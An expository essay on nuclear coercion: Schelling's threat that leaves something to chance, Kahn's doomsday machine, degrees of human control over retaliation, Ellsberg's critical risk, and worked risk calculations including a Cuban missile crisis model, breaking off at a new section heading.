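# Threats that leave something to chance: deterrence between human control and automation

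## Why are some threats hard to believe?

Deterrence is threatening someone to stop them from acting. Compellence, a term from the American economist Thomas Schelling, is threatening someone to make them act or undo something they have already done. Political scientists call both coercion. Parents and police officers coerce people every day, but much of the theory dates from the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each acquired enough nuclear weapons to ruin the other and had to work out what such weapons were good for. Even winning a war between them would have been close to a catastrophe, but they could still bargain with the power to hurt, as Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

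A deterrent threat can stand for decades while nothing happens, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviets that he would wait for their answer until hell froze over. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, calls this a dramatic statement but a bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the wait to get their missiles working. Giving in to a compellent threat also hurts the target's pride more, because everyone can see it, whereas a deterred state can claim that it never meant to attack.

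Both kinds of threat depend on credibility, the target's belief that the threatener will carry out the threat if defied. Unlike a promise, which its maker has to fulfil when it succeeds, a threat has to be carried out when it fails. By then the target has already acted, and carrying out the threat harms the threatener too. A shopkeeper who swears to burn down his own shop if anyone steals an apple will have no reason to do so once the apple is gone, and thieves can work this out in advance.

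Nuclear threats become extremely hard to believe once both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. According to the editors' introduction to Albert Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a deterrent force must absorb the first blow and still strike back decisively, so deterrence depends on the forces that would survive. A state that launches nuclear weapons at an opponent with such a force should expect to be destroyed in return.

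Few people doubt that this deters a large nuclear attack on the homeland. The doubts concern lesser attacks and, above all, the defence of allies. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of nuclear threats and automation, divides scholars into sceptics and believers. Among the sceptics, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence in case studies and statistics that nuclear weapons help a state with anything beyond self-defence, which they attributed to the low credibility of the threats. Matthew Kroenig, a believer, holds that a state can coerce a nuclear rival by raising the risk of nuclear use without intending to reach it.

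States without nuclear weapons have often discounted the threat of nuclear attack too. In a 2008 preface to his book, Schelling counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the American war in Vietnam and Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Argentina's rulers seized territory from a nuclear power and evidently did not expect a nuclear reply. These cases are only partly relevant to the superpowers, though, because moral revulsion and political consequences held the nuclear states back, rather than fear of nuclear retaliation.

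The size of a threat can also make it hard to believe, because an opponent can take small steps that nobody would answer with a general war. Strategists call these salami tactics. Schelling illustrated them with a child who is told not to go into the water. The child puts only his feet in, then wades a little further, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. Slantchev applies the same reasoning to Cold War Berlin, where an opponent could send some military advisers, then a few tank brigades, then close a road, without any single step clearly counting as the invasion that would bring the nuclear response.

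### The game of Chicken

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, represent this kind of confrontation with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses face. If neither swerves, both die. The payoffs below are Slantchev's for an international crisis, with "drives straight" in place of his "escalates". Each cell gives driver A's payoff first, then driver B's.

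| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

A driver's best choice depends on a guess about the other. If A expects B to drive straight, A should swerve, since −1 is better than −5. If A expects B to swerve, A should drive straight, since 1 is better than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one driver wins and the other gives way, and the table offers no means of telling which driver will be which. (Game theorists call a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium: neither player can gain by changing course alone.)

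In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose B drives straight with probability *x*. Driving straight then gives A an average payoff of −5*x* + 1(1 − *x*), or 1 − 6*x*, while swerving gives −*x*. The two are equal when *x* is one fifth, so if each driver goes straight one time in five, neither has a reason to change. They crash 4% of the time, each swerves alone 16% of the time, and both swerve the remaining 64%. B's average payoff is 0.04(−5) + 0.16(1) + 0.16(−1) + 0.64(0) = −0.2.

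Now suppose B throws his steering wheel out of the window while A is watching. B can no longer swerve, so that column disappears from the table. A can only choose between −1 for swerving and −5 for driving straight, so A swerves. By giving up an option, B gets 1 instead of the −0.2 he could have expected. Slantchev calls this burning bridges, after armies that destroyed the bridges behind them so that their soldiers could not retreat.

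Throwing out the steering wheel works for B only if A sees it happen and B has no spare, which is why Slantchev insists that a commitment be observable and irreversible. A must also still be able to steer. If A's wheel is already gone, throwing out B's makes a crash certain.

A car without a steering wheel keeps going by itself, but a nuclear attack normally needs an order. Until somebody gives that order, the leader who made the threat can still choose between backing down (−1) and disaster (−5), and the rival can see that backing down is better. To make a commitment like throwing away the wheel, the leader has to give up control over whether the order is given.

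### A person who can back down, a machine that cannot

If a person decides whether to carry out a threat, that person has a human veto, the power to stop the action at the last moment. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, expected leaders to use it even after an attack on their own country. He argued that nations do not destroy themselves in cold blood, and that a president whose anger had cooled for long enough would see that revenge could not undo the damage (reproduced in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings; Wohlstetter, 2010). If he is right, a rival has some reason to expect restraint when the threat calls for retaliation.

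Declaring more resolve does not solve this problem. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that the United States publish a "price list" naming the loss of population that the Soviet Union would suffer for attacking each protected country, and accept that an American city of equivalent size would probably be destroyed in exchange. Schelling disliked the idea. Publishing such a list would also leave the president as free as before not to carry out the threat.

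Herman Kahn's doomsday machine would retaliate without a human decision. He described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, engineers would build a device solely to kill everyone on Earth. They would bury it thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device, and no one could stop it. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would also kill his own population.

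Kahn described the machine to show where a common way of thinking led, not to recommend it. He judged it against six properties he thought a deterrent should have: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. The machine does extremely well on the early items. No punishment could be more frightening. It is inexorable because the target cannot talk or bomb its way out once the condition is met, and persuasive because the threat does not depend on anyone's courage or anger. It is also cheap by the standards of nuclear forces. Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague at RAND, recalled one reason in an extract that WTTW published: the device could sit at home or in the ocean, so nobody had to send warheads halfway round the world.

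It is more doubtful that a fully automatic system can be safe from accidents. Kahn set coding errors aside as "an important technical consideration" and did not rest his case on them. Slantchev argues that sensors sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere, and a fully automatic system would then cause the disaster by mistake. He concludes that sound judgment generally needs a person in the loop, which means the system is no longer fully automatic. Kahn did recognize how much people cared about avoiding accidents, reporting that most preferred a force that a clever attack could defeat to an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war.

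The doomsday machine fails the test of control. Kahn granted that it maximises the chance that deterrence will work, but objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". A human trigger would not have satisfied him either, because he thought no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He believed most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine.

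A doomsday machine is also poorly suited to deterring lesser offences. In Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", a computer follows world affairs and ends the world if the Soviet Union violates any part of a criminal code that the United States has written for it. Kahn pointed out that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. He said of the threat of general war against minor provocations, "If credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with." If it was not credible, allies would not trust it to protect them.

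### Degrees of human control

Most real arrangements for using force fall between the president with second thoughts and the buried device, and they differ in what happens when nobody intervenes.

When a leader must decide each step, nothing happens by default. Slantchev gives the example of the fail-safe procedure for American bombers. Crews flew to a holding point outside Soviet territory and turned for home unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a radio failure would not start a war. It would have started one if the crews had been told to fly on unless recalled. The procedure is about as safe as an armed bomber force can be, but it doesn't make the threat to attack any easier to believe.

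A leader can give up some of that control through pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinate commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various forms, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Pre-delegation makes the threat more credible if the commander is less tempted than the president to hold back. That may well be true of an officer who has a clear mission to defend the country and is away from the arguments of a civilian cabinet. The commander may also fire when the president would not have wanted it. But he is still a person who can hesitate or refuse, and Slantchev warns that a rival may not believe the president has delegated the authority at all. A ruler used to deciding everything himself may assume that his opponent does too.

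At a higher level of automation, a machine acts unless a person stops it, so doubt and delay make action more likely. This is a form of partial automation, in which machines take some steps towards using force while people keep some power to start, stop or override it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it and let it fire. Giving people a veto does not establish how often they will use it. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if contact with the leadership failed, combined automation with pre-delegation.

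At the fully automatic extreme, a machine carries out the threat and nobody can stop it. The rival then cannot hope for a change of heart, provided that it knows about the machine. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's machine, the Soviet leader has installed the device but not yet announced it when an American officer, acting without authority, sends the bomber that sets it off. A leader can also bluff by announcing an automatic response that does not exist. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, once claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. The claim required no action from him and committed him to nothing that Americans could inspect.

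Each move along this scale makes a change of heart less likely to save the target, and makes an error harder to stop. These two effects are less tightly linked if, as Kahn suggested, nations may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction than by the certainty of lesser damage. He also suggested that even an enemy who is sure that no sane leader would use nuclear weapons cannot rule out their use by accident or in desperation.

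Schelling turned that residual danger into a strategy he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A state that could not credibly threaten to start a ruinous war could still take steps that created a real risk of one starting without anyone's decision, much as a climber can frighten a companion roped to him by moving closer to the edge. The target would then have to fear the risk itself, whether or not it believed the threatener would choose war.

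## What is a threat that leaves something to chance?

Before turning to nuclear war, Schelling (1960) considered the simpler problem of what to do when the only available threat is too big. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he gave the example of someone who has a grenade but would rather have tear gas. The owner can't explode half a grenade, but can threaten a percentage chance that it will go off. Schelling used fines to show that this amounts to a smaller threat. If both sides would be fined when the target defies the threat, a 50% chance of the full fine costs them as much on average as a certain fine of half the size.

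Schelling argues for limiting the size of a threat because threats sometimes fail. An oversized threat does no harm if it works, but the threatener may have misjudged what the other side wants, the message may not get through, or the other side may already have committed itself to a course it can't leave. He imagines burglars who steal for money, whom a moderate chance of prison will deter, and burglars who steal for fun, whom no available punishment will deter. Raising the chance of punishment beyond what deters the first group gains nothing, and it leaves the threatener worse off whenever the burglar steals for fun.

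The threatened harm can also happen while the target is complying. A watchdog that bites trespassers will probably bite some innocent passers-by too. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can't make this threat without starting to carry it out, and he is in danger himself until the hitchhiker has understood and complied. The threat works only because the danger grows gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never go that fast.

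None of this explains why a target would believe a nuclear threat. Schelling assumes in his arithmetic that the threatener can commit himself to carrying out the punishment if the coin comes up tails. But a president whose coin came up tails would still have to give the order for nuclear war, and would have no more reason to give it than before the toss.

### A decision that is partly out of the threatener's hands

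Schelling takes up this problem in the following chapter, where he writes that a threat usually has to take the form "I will", because "I may" admits that the speaker still has a choice. The target can then guess that the speaker would rather not carry out the threat. If the speaker lets the offence pass, the target learns that it guessed correctly.

Schelling makes an exception for threats in which "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". The uncertainty in these threats has to come from something other than the threatener's will, such as an accident, a third party, a faulty decision process, or events that nobody fully understands.

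Schelling's main example is inadvertent war, which might begin with a false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic, or one side's misreading of the other. Suppose that whenever the Soviet Union puts pressure on another country, American forces go on alert and Soviet forces do the same. Each side has more reason to react quickly, because the other may strike first, so a mistake becomes more likely. When the Soviets ease the pressure, the danger falls, which gives them a reason to ease it.

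Washington can make such a threat without intending to, because an alert is a sensible precaution that also raises the danger of war. Schelling thought that governments should generally keep the chance of accidental war to a minimum.

He also argued that a crisis that ends peacefully does not discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. This is right about a single crisis, but a government that has come through twenty unharmed has some reason to lower its estimate of the risk. The argument is also hard to test, because one peaceful outcome is almost as likely if the risk is small as if there is none.

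Schelling's account covers cool-headed governments as well as reckless ones. Any government has to act on incomplete evidence, and in a crisis its decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and whether a particular study is finished. Two governments may each misjudge how firmly the other has committed itself, until neither can back down. He concluded that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, so none can fully predict even its own behaviour.

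### Bluffing, rolling dice and losing control

In Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, a government enters a situation in which war may come even though the people in charge are trying to prevent it. This differs from a bluff, in which the government hints at retaliation but intends to do nothing. It also differs from a promise to roll a die and act on the result, which creates a real chance of retaliation but still requires somebody to act.

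The common advice to "keep the enemy guessing" can blur these cases. Schelling thought it was a mistake if it meant keeping the enemy unsure whether the government would choose to retaliate, since the enemy can guess that the government would prefer not to. He observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that nobody supposed Churchill had been up all night checking the calculations before saying that the British would fight on the beaches. Declaring war over Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, and an opponent can try to guess how a policy decision will come out.

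A letter to the journal Inference describes what Schelling prescribed as "ambiguity, not irrationality", including threats that are not entirely clear. The letter is right that he wasn't recommending a show of madness, but he didn't think vague wording was enough. He contrasted a vague declaration about a neutral country with getting so involved there, through troops or other commitments, that the government itself is unsure whether it could avoid a fight. He thought only the second would really keep an enemy guessing.

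Schelling illustrated the same distinction with two climbers roped together. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. A climber who moves down it may slip in spite of his best efforts and drag the other with him. In *Arms and Influence* he added loose ground, gusts of wind and a tendency to dizziness, all of which make the approach dangerous without anybody deciding to fall. If the brink were a sharp cliff edge, as people often picture it, a climber could stand there firmly and decide whether to jump. He could not frighten his companion, who would know that he did not want to jump. Brinkmanship, in this sense, means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields first.

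A threat can also depend on the roll of a die, if nobody has to act on the result. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain combination comes up. The owner tells the Soviets the odds, starts the box, and demonstrates that nothing can stop it until they meet his demands. The more automatic the box is, the less the Soviets gain by waiting to see whether he will lose his nerve. The odds of war have to be low, because the box may start one before the Soviets have had time to comply.

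He then offered an analogy closer to what a state could actually do. A European country with a few nuclear weapons orders the Soviet Union out of Hungary and threatens terrible damage. The Soviets ignore the threat because carrying it out would be suicidal. So the country starts sending one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each with a nuclear weapon and a random device that may set it off somewhere along the way. Some may explode over cities, some over empty land, and some not at all. Neither government wants total war, but with missiles flying and Soviet forces responding as they see fit, neither can be sure of preventing it. Schelling used this example, which he wasn't recommending, to explain what a government might be doing when it sends an armoured column towards Berlin that is too small to win a battle there.

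### Why fight a war that might get bigger?

Schelling thought that a limited war, in which both sides hold back from all-out destruction, makes all-out war more likely whether or not either side wants it. The usual account leaves this out and treats limited war as a sequence of choices, in which the West resists a moderate attack on a moderate scale and the Soviets then decide whether to give up or use more force. Because the attacker has to consider the risk of all-out war along with casualties and lost territory, a defender who expects to lose the local battle may still deter the attack.

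A threat that leaves something to chance is easier to believe than a threat of immediate all-out war. In Schelling's account, the added risk must be small enough for the Soviets to believe that the West would create it, and large enough to make their gains not worth having. The threat is also safer if the attack goes ahead anyway, perhaps because the attacker's advance has too much momentum to stop or because an ally is carrying it out. A defender who had threatened certain war would then have to start one or lose credibility. A defender who had threatened a one-in-twenty risk of general war could carry out the threat and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

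Schelling concluded that the losing side in a limited war may mainly aim to keep the risk of a larger war moderate but above zero, rather than to make sure the war stays limited. This takes actions that leave everyone a little less sure of keeping control, such as bringing in new weapons, sending more troops, fighting over a wider area or taking on headstrong allies. Simply announcing that its readiness for total war has risen from 2% yesterday to 7% today would not be enough.

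Schelling's historical support for this is thin. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky. He suggested that fear of a larger war, and not just of losing a small one, may have deterred the Chinese or the Soviets over Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists. He offered no evidence of what Soviet or Chinese leaders were thinking, so these are plausible readings of the two crises, not tests of the theory.

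Starting something dangerous does not by itself win the dispute, because if the threatener can still stop it, the target may hold firm and wait for him to stop. Schelling conceded this in a footnote, but pointed out that the threatener has still improved his position, since the opponent no longer wins by default if nobody does anything. Both sides are now under the same pressure, and each has to decide how much longer it can stand the danger.

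In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this a competition in risk taking and illustrated it with a game of chess in which both players suffer a disaster worse than losing if one player's knight and the other's queen are both across the centre line. Careful players would never let this happen, because whoever crosses first blocks the other, who could follow only by causing the disaster on purpose. Schelling then changed the rule so that a referee rolls a die when both pieces are across, and only one number brings disaster. A player can now cross second without making disaster certain, and the opponent must either withdraw or risk another roll. He saw the Cuban missile crisis in the same way, since its moves would have made no sense if they had led predictably to a major war or had carried no danger.

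Ellsberg described the Berlin crisis in similar terms in a 1959 lecture. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, he said each side was trying to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to armed conflict.

### What has to be true of the risk

Schelling never lists conditions, but his examples work only if the danger is real, the target can see it, defiance increases it, and compliance ends it. He states some of these conditions much more firmly than others.

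Schelling is most explicit that the danger must be real. In one example he threatens to tip over a rowing boat unless his companion rows. The verbal threat is unconvincing, but rocking the boat may work. To do this, he writes, "I must really put the boat in jeopardy".

Schelling's definition of brinkmanship requires a "recognizable risk of war". In his roulette box example, the owner even tells the Soviets the exact odds. The risk is less clear in real crises. In his image of the brink as a slope, neither the climber nor the onlookers can be sure how slippery it is, and governments do not like to advertise that they are prone to panic and false alarms. Schelling thought they didn't need to, because "these things go without saying". He therefore requires the target to recognize the risk, but mostly assumes that it will.

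The link with defiance appears in his account of alerts and in his picture of Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each raising the daily chance of general war as the enemy advances. He presents this link as a description of how crises probably work, with the qualification "if a mechanism like this exists". He does not consider what would follow if the danger were much the same whatever the Soviets did.

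In compellence, the threatener starts the danger and then waits for the target to act. Schelling states that the target must be able to comply soon enough to keep the accumulated danger tolerable. He only implies this requirement for deterrence, when he remarks that the risk would fall as the Soviets relaxed their pressure on other countries.

These requirements distinguish conditional risk, the probability of disaster if the target defies the threat, from background risk, the probability of disaster even if it complies. Only the difference between them gives the target a reason to comply. A faulty warning system that might start a war at any time is dangerous, but even a rival who knows about it has no more reason to comply, because complying would not reduce the risk.

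### Ellsberg's critical risk

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published text of another 1959 lecture, approaches threats from the victim's side, using a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept the result. Slate (2013) introduces the lecture with a case from December 1958, in which a robber threatened a bank teller with acid. Throwing the acid would bring the robber no money and a longer prison sentence.

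The teller might hand over the money even if she isn't sure the robber would carry out his threat. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) uses the term critical risk for the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between two options. In blackmail, it is the probability of punishment at which the victim is indifferent between complying and resisting. The threat works if the victim's estimate is higher than that. The critical risk is low when the demand is small and the punishment is terrible, so a threat that is probably a bluff can still succeed.

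Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). All four affect what the victim expects the threatener to choose. Schelling added a danger that remains even if the victim is certain that the threatener would choose peace.

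A state's critical risk, the chance of war at which it would give way, is the same whatever the source of its fear. If a state would give way at a 10% chance of nuclear war, it should not matter whether the 10% comes from doubts about the president's sanity or about radar operators. Ellsberg's threshold requires only that the victim believe in the danger, so a successful bluff would work as well. Schelling requires real danger because he also thinks an intelligent opponent will see through a threat that its maker can freely abandon. Ellsberg did not think logic could settle such matters, since the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, and he regarded successful blackmail as an art.

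His 1960 paper applies critical risk to another decision, whether to launch a nuclear attack first, and there a rising fear of war has the opposite effect. The Soviets can wait or strike. If they wait, there is some chance that the United States will strike them. As The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reported from his third lecture, the Soviet Union might not hesitate to attack if Khrushchev became convinced that there was some probability of America striking first. The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which striking and waiting look equally good to the Soviets:

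critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck first)

Suppose the Soviets value peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100. Their critical risk is then 40%, so they will wait unless they think an American attack is at least that likely. To keep the peace, the United States should want this risk threshold to be high. Ellsberg recommended protecting American retaliatory forces, for example in submarines, because the Soviets would then gain less from a surprise attack.

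He contrasted this with a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviets could destroy such missiles in a surprise attack, so striking first would leave them about as well off as before. Being struck first would become much worse, because the missiles would add to an American attack. If the value of being struck first fell from −100 to −160 in the example, the critical risk would drop from 40% to 25%. The Soviets would also have more reason to expect an American attack, since the missiles would make attacking more rewarding for the United States. A false alarm that they would previously have waited out could now persuade them to launch. Giving way in a political dispute would not protect them from such an alarm.

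## How much risk does such a threat need, and what does it cost?

The background risk, *p*, includes the chance that a false alarm starts a war even after one side has given way. The conditional risk, *q*, is the risk the target runs if it defies the threat. Simple arithmetic shows how large *q* has to be for a threat to work, and how quickly *p* can make the threat not worth having. The values are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

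### When does the target give way?

Suppose the target gains *g* if it defies the threat and escapes disaster, and loses *L* if disaster comes. Defying then pays (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average. Complying gives up the gain but still leaves the target exposed to the background risk, so it pays −*pL*. The target does better by complying when

*q* > (*g* + *pL*) ÷ (*g* + *L*)

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 99, the target thinks a disaster is 99 times as bad as the prize is good. With no background risk, the threshold is then 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. Schelling derived the same minimum for his randomized threats, and it is also Ellsberg's critical risk for a blackmail victim.

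Now suppose that *p* is 2%. The threshold becomes (1 + 1.98) ÷ 100, or about 3%. A conditional risk of 2%, twice what the threatener needed before, now has no effect, because the target faces the same 2% whatever it does.

The threatener needs a gap between the two risks of (1 − *p*)*g* ÷ (*g* + *L*), which is the threshold minus *p*. The gap is 1 percentage point when *p* is zero and 0.98 when *p* is 2%. It shrinks because a target that may face disaster anyway has a little less to gain by defying. A state with a background risk of 10% and a conditional risk of 11% deters about as well as a state with risks of zero and 1%, but it is in far more danger.

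In practice the two risks may rise together. Schelling made them proportional in the case of his watchdog, and kept the same minimum for *q*. That is correct if the accident can only happen before the target has had time to choose, as with his speeding driver, because the target then faces that risk whether or not it complies. But nuclear forces can stay dangerous after the target has complied. If the background risk is always half the conditional risk, the minimum for *q* rises from 1% to about 2%. If it is nine tenths, the minimum is about 9%, and a risk of more than 8% would remain after the target complied.

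### What does the threat cost its maker?

The threatener also faces losses, say *v* = 2 if the target defies the threat and gets its way, and *D* = 99 if there is a disaster. Suppose that 80% of targets yield to a threat whose risk is above their threshold, and that the other 20% defy it whatever the risk, like the burglars in Schelling's example who steal for fun.

If the threatener makes no threat, every target takes what it wants and the threatener loses 2. If it makes a threat with no background risk and a conditional risk of 2%, it loses nothing when a target yields. When a target defies, it loses 0.02 × 99 + 0.98 × 2, or 3.94, on average. Since only a fifth of targets defy, its average loss across all targets is about 0.79, well below the 2 it loses without a threat.

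If both risks rise by 2 points, the gap between them stays the same, so the same targets yield. But the threatener now runs a 2% risk of disaster with each of them.

| | Cost if the target yields | Cost if the target defies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | (no target yields) | 2 | 2 |
| *p* = 0, *q* = 2% | 0 | 3.94 | 0.79 |
| *p* = 2%, *q* = 4% | 1.98 | 5.88 | 2.76 |

The second threat deters as many targets as the first but leaves the threatener worse off than making no threat. Even if every target yielded, the threatener's loss would be 1.98, almost as much as from losing every dispute. With the gap held at 2 points, the threat stops being worthwhile once the background risk exceeds about 1.2%.

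A percentage point of background risk adds about four times as much to the threatener's overall risk as a point of conditional risk, because the threatener runs background risk with the 80% of targets who comply and conditional risk only with the 20% who defy. The ratio grows as more targets comply. If 99% did, nearly all of the remaining danger would come from background risk.

The comparison counts the whole background risk as a cost of the threat, which is correct only if the risk would be absent without the threat. A state whose missiles already carry a 2% risk of accidental war faces that risk whether or not it threatens anyone. Making no threat would then cost it 3.94, so the threat, at 2.76, would be the better choice. To judge a proposal to loosen control over nuclear weapons, one would therefore want to know how much it adds to *p* and how much to *q*.

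With no background risk, the conditional risk *q* can also be too high. On these figures, the threat is better than doing nothing as long as *q* is below about 8%. If targets divide as neatly as the burglars do, the threatener should choose a risk barely above the lower limit. If their thresholds are spread out, a higher *q* makes some of the more stubborn targets comply, but the threatener has to weigh that against the extra danger when others still defy the threat.

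The size of the disaster makes little difference as long as the background risk is zero. If it were ten times as bad for both sides, the threatener could cut *q* to a tenth and get roughly the same compliance at roughly the same expected loss. The result depends on how much each side cares about the dispute and how many targets will defy. When the disaster is very large and equally bad for both, some threat is worth making if *v* ÷ *g* is greater than the odds of defiance, which here are 20 to 80, or one quarter.

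Background risk does not shrink in the same way. A faulty radar gives no fewer false alarms when the weapons it controls become more destructive. With a disaster of 990 instead of 99, the threatener could tolerate only about 0.12% background risk, so its engineers would have to make the whole system ten times safer just to keep the threat as attractive as before.

### The same risk, year after year

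These calculations treat the dispute as a single event, but a state that relies on nuclear deterrence may do so for decades. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26% over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰) and almost 40% over fifty. To keep the thirty-year risk to 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 3,000.

The conditional risk accumulates only while somebody is defying the threat. A deterrent that nobody challenges for thirty years may never expose its owner to *q* at all, but the owner bears the background risk in every one of those years. Suppose that the territory it protects is worth 2 once and for all, and that the background risk is only one in a thousand a year. After 21 years the expected loss from accidents alone exceeds the value of the territory. (If the territory is worth 2 afresh each year, the single-year comparison is the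 right one, and such a small risk is easily worth running.)

A constant yearly rate is a simplification, since alerts probably raise the danger in a crisis. If rivals caused the crises by defying a threat, much of the risk would belong to *q*, which would help deterrence. Crises with other causes, such as a coup in a third country, would add to *p*.

Accumulating risk also puts pressure on a target that has already defied the threat. If the target has seized territory and the danger will last until it withdraws, a risk of 0.1% a day passes the 1% threshold on the eleventh day. But the target can't undo the risk it has already run, so each day it has to weigh only the risk ahead. If it expects the threatener to give up tomorrow, it may accept one more day of danger. A steady risk that would be large enough over a month may therefore fail because the target never expects the danger to last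 that long.

### Large enough to work, small enough to accept

Avinash Dixit, Susan Skeath and David Reiley name these two limits in *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of their textbook *Games of Strategy*. The risk of disaster must be high enough to make the target give way, which they call the effectiveness condition, and low enough for the threatener to want to make the threat, which they call the acceptability condition. They apply both to the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy did not know how firmly the Soviets would resist his demand to remove their missiles.

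They allow for two kinds of Soviet government. A soft one would rather withdraw than fight a nuclear war, and a hard-line one would rather fight. They admit that the payoffs are guesses.

| Outcome | United States | Soft Soviets | Hard-line Soviets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles stay | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Nuclear war | −10 | −8 | −4 |

Let *h* be the chance that the Soviets are hard-line. The textbook calls this *p*, but here *p* is the background risk, which this model leaves out. A threat of certain war would give the United States a payoff of −10 with probability *h* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 11*h*. This beats the −2 from accepting the missiles only if *h* is below 3/11, or about 27%. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. Dixit, Skeath and Reiley treat this as his estimate of *h*, which makes a threat of certain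 war too dangerous.

So they let Kennedy threaten only a probability *q* of war, with the United States accepting the missiles if war does not come. Soft Soviets who defy him get 2 − 10*q* on average, and they withdraw if that is worse than −4, which means that *q* must exceed 60%. If they do withdraw, the American average is 1 − 3*h* − 8*qh*, which is better than −2 as long as

*q* < 0.375 × (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

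Both conditions can hold only if *h*, the probability that the Soviets are hard-line, is below about 38%. Above that level, any risk large enough to make soft Soviets back down is more than the United States should accept. Below 27%, even a threat of certain war is acceptable, although a smaller risk is better. Brinkmanship is needed only when *h* is between 27% and about 38%.

The same formula gives a required risk of 60% here and 1% in the earlier illustration because the payoffs differ. Compared with withdrawing, the soft Soviets gain 6 if they defy safely and lose 4 if war comes, so the threshold is 6 ÷ (6 + 4). In the earlier illustration, the loss was 99 times the gain. If both superpowers had rated nuclear war at −100, the required risk would drop to about 6%. The largest acceptable risk would fall too, and a threat would be worthwhile only up to an *h* of about 34%, close to the textbook's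 38%. The model is therefore fairly steady on whether Kennedy should have made a threat at all, but of little use for estimating how dangerous the threat had to be.

The textbook's reading of Kennedy's estimate is also open to doubt. In the probabilistic version, war requires both that the Soviets are hard-line (probability *h*) and that the dangerous mechanism goes off (probability *q*), so the chance of war is *h* times *q*. If Kennedy meant that this combined chance was one in three, and *q* was 60%, then *h* was about 56%. By the textbook's own figures, he should then have let the missiles stay.

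Small mistakes can have the same effect. *Brinkmanship* includes a case in which Kennedy thinks *h* is 35% and creates a risk of 65%, which satisfies both conditions. If *h* is really 40%, that risk is more than he should accept. If withdrawing would humiliate the Soviets a little more than he supposes (−5 instead of −4), they will give way only if the risk is above 70%, and his threat fails.

Since Kennedy couldn't calculate the right level of risk, the textbook has him start with something quite safe and raise the danger gradually until one side reaches its limit. The televised speech announcing a naval blockade might carry a risk of about 1%, and putting the blockade into effect somewhat more. This keeps him from starting too high, but it exposes both sides to danger at every step, and disaster can strike before either has found out how much risk it would accept. Kennedy also had to be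 able to reduce the danger quickly once the Soviets complied. If they thought he couldn't hold back his own generals, they faced a high *p* and would have gained little by giving in.

### A version with two threateners

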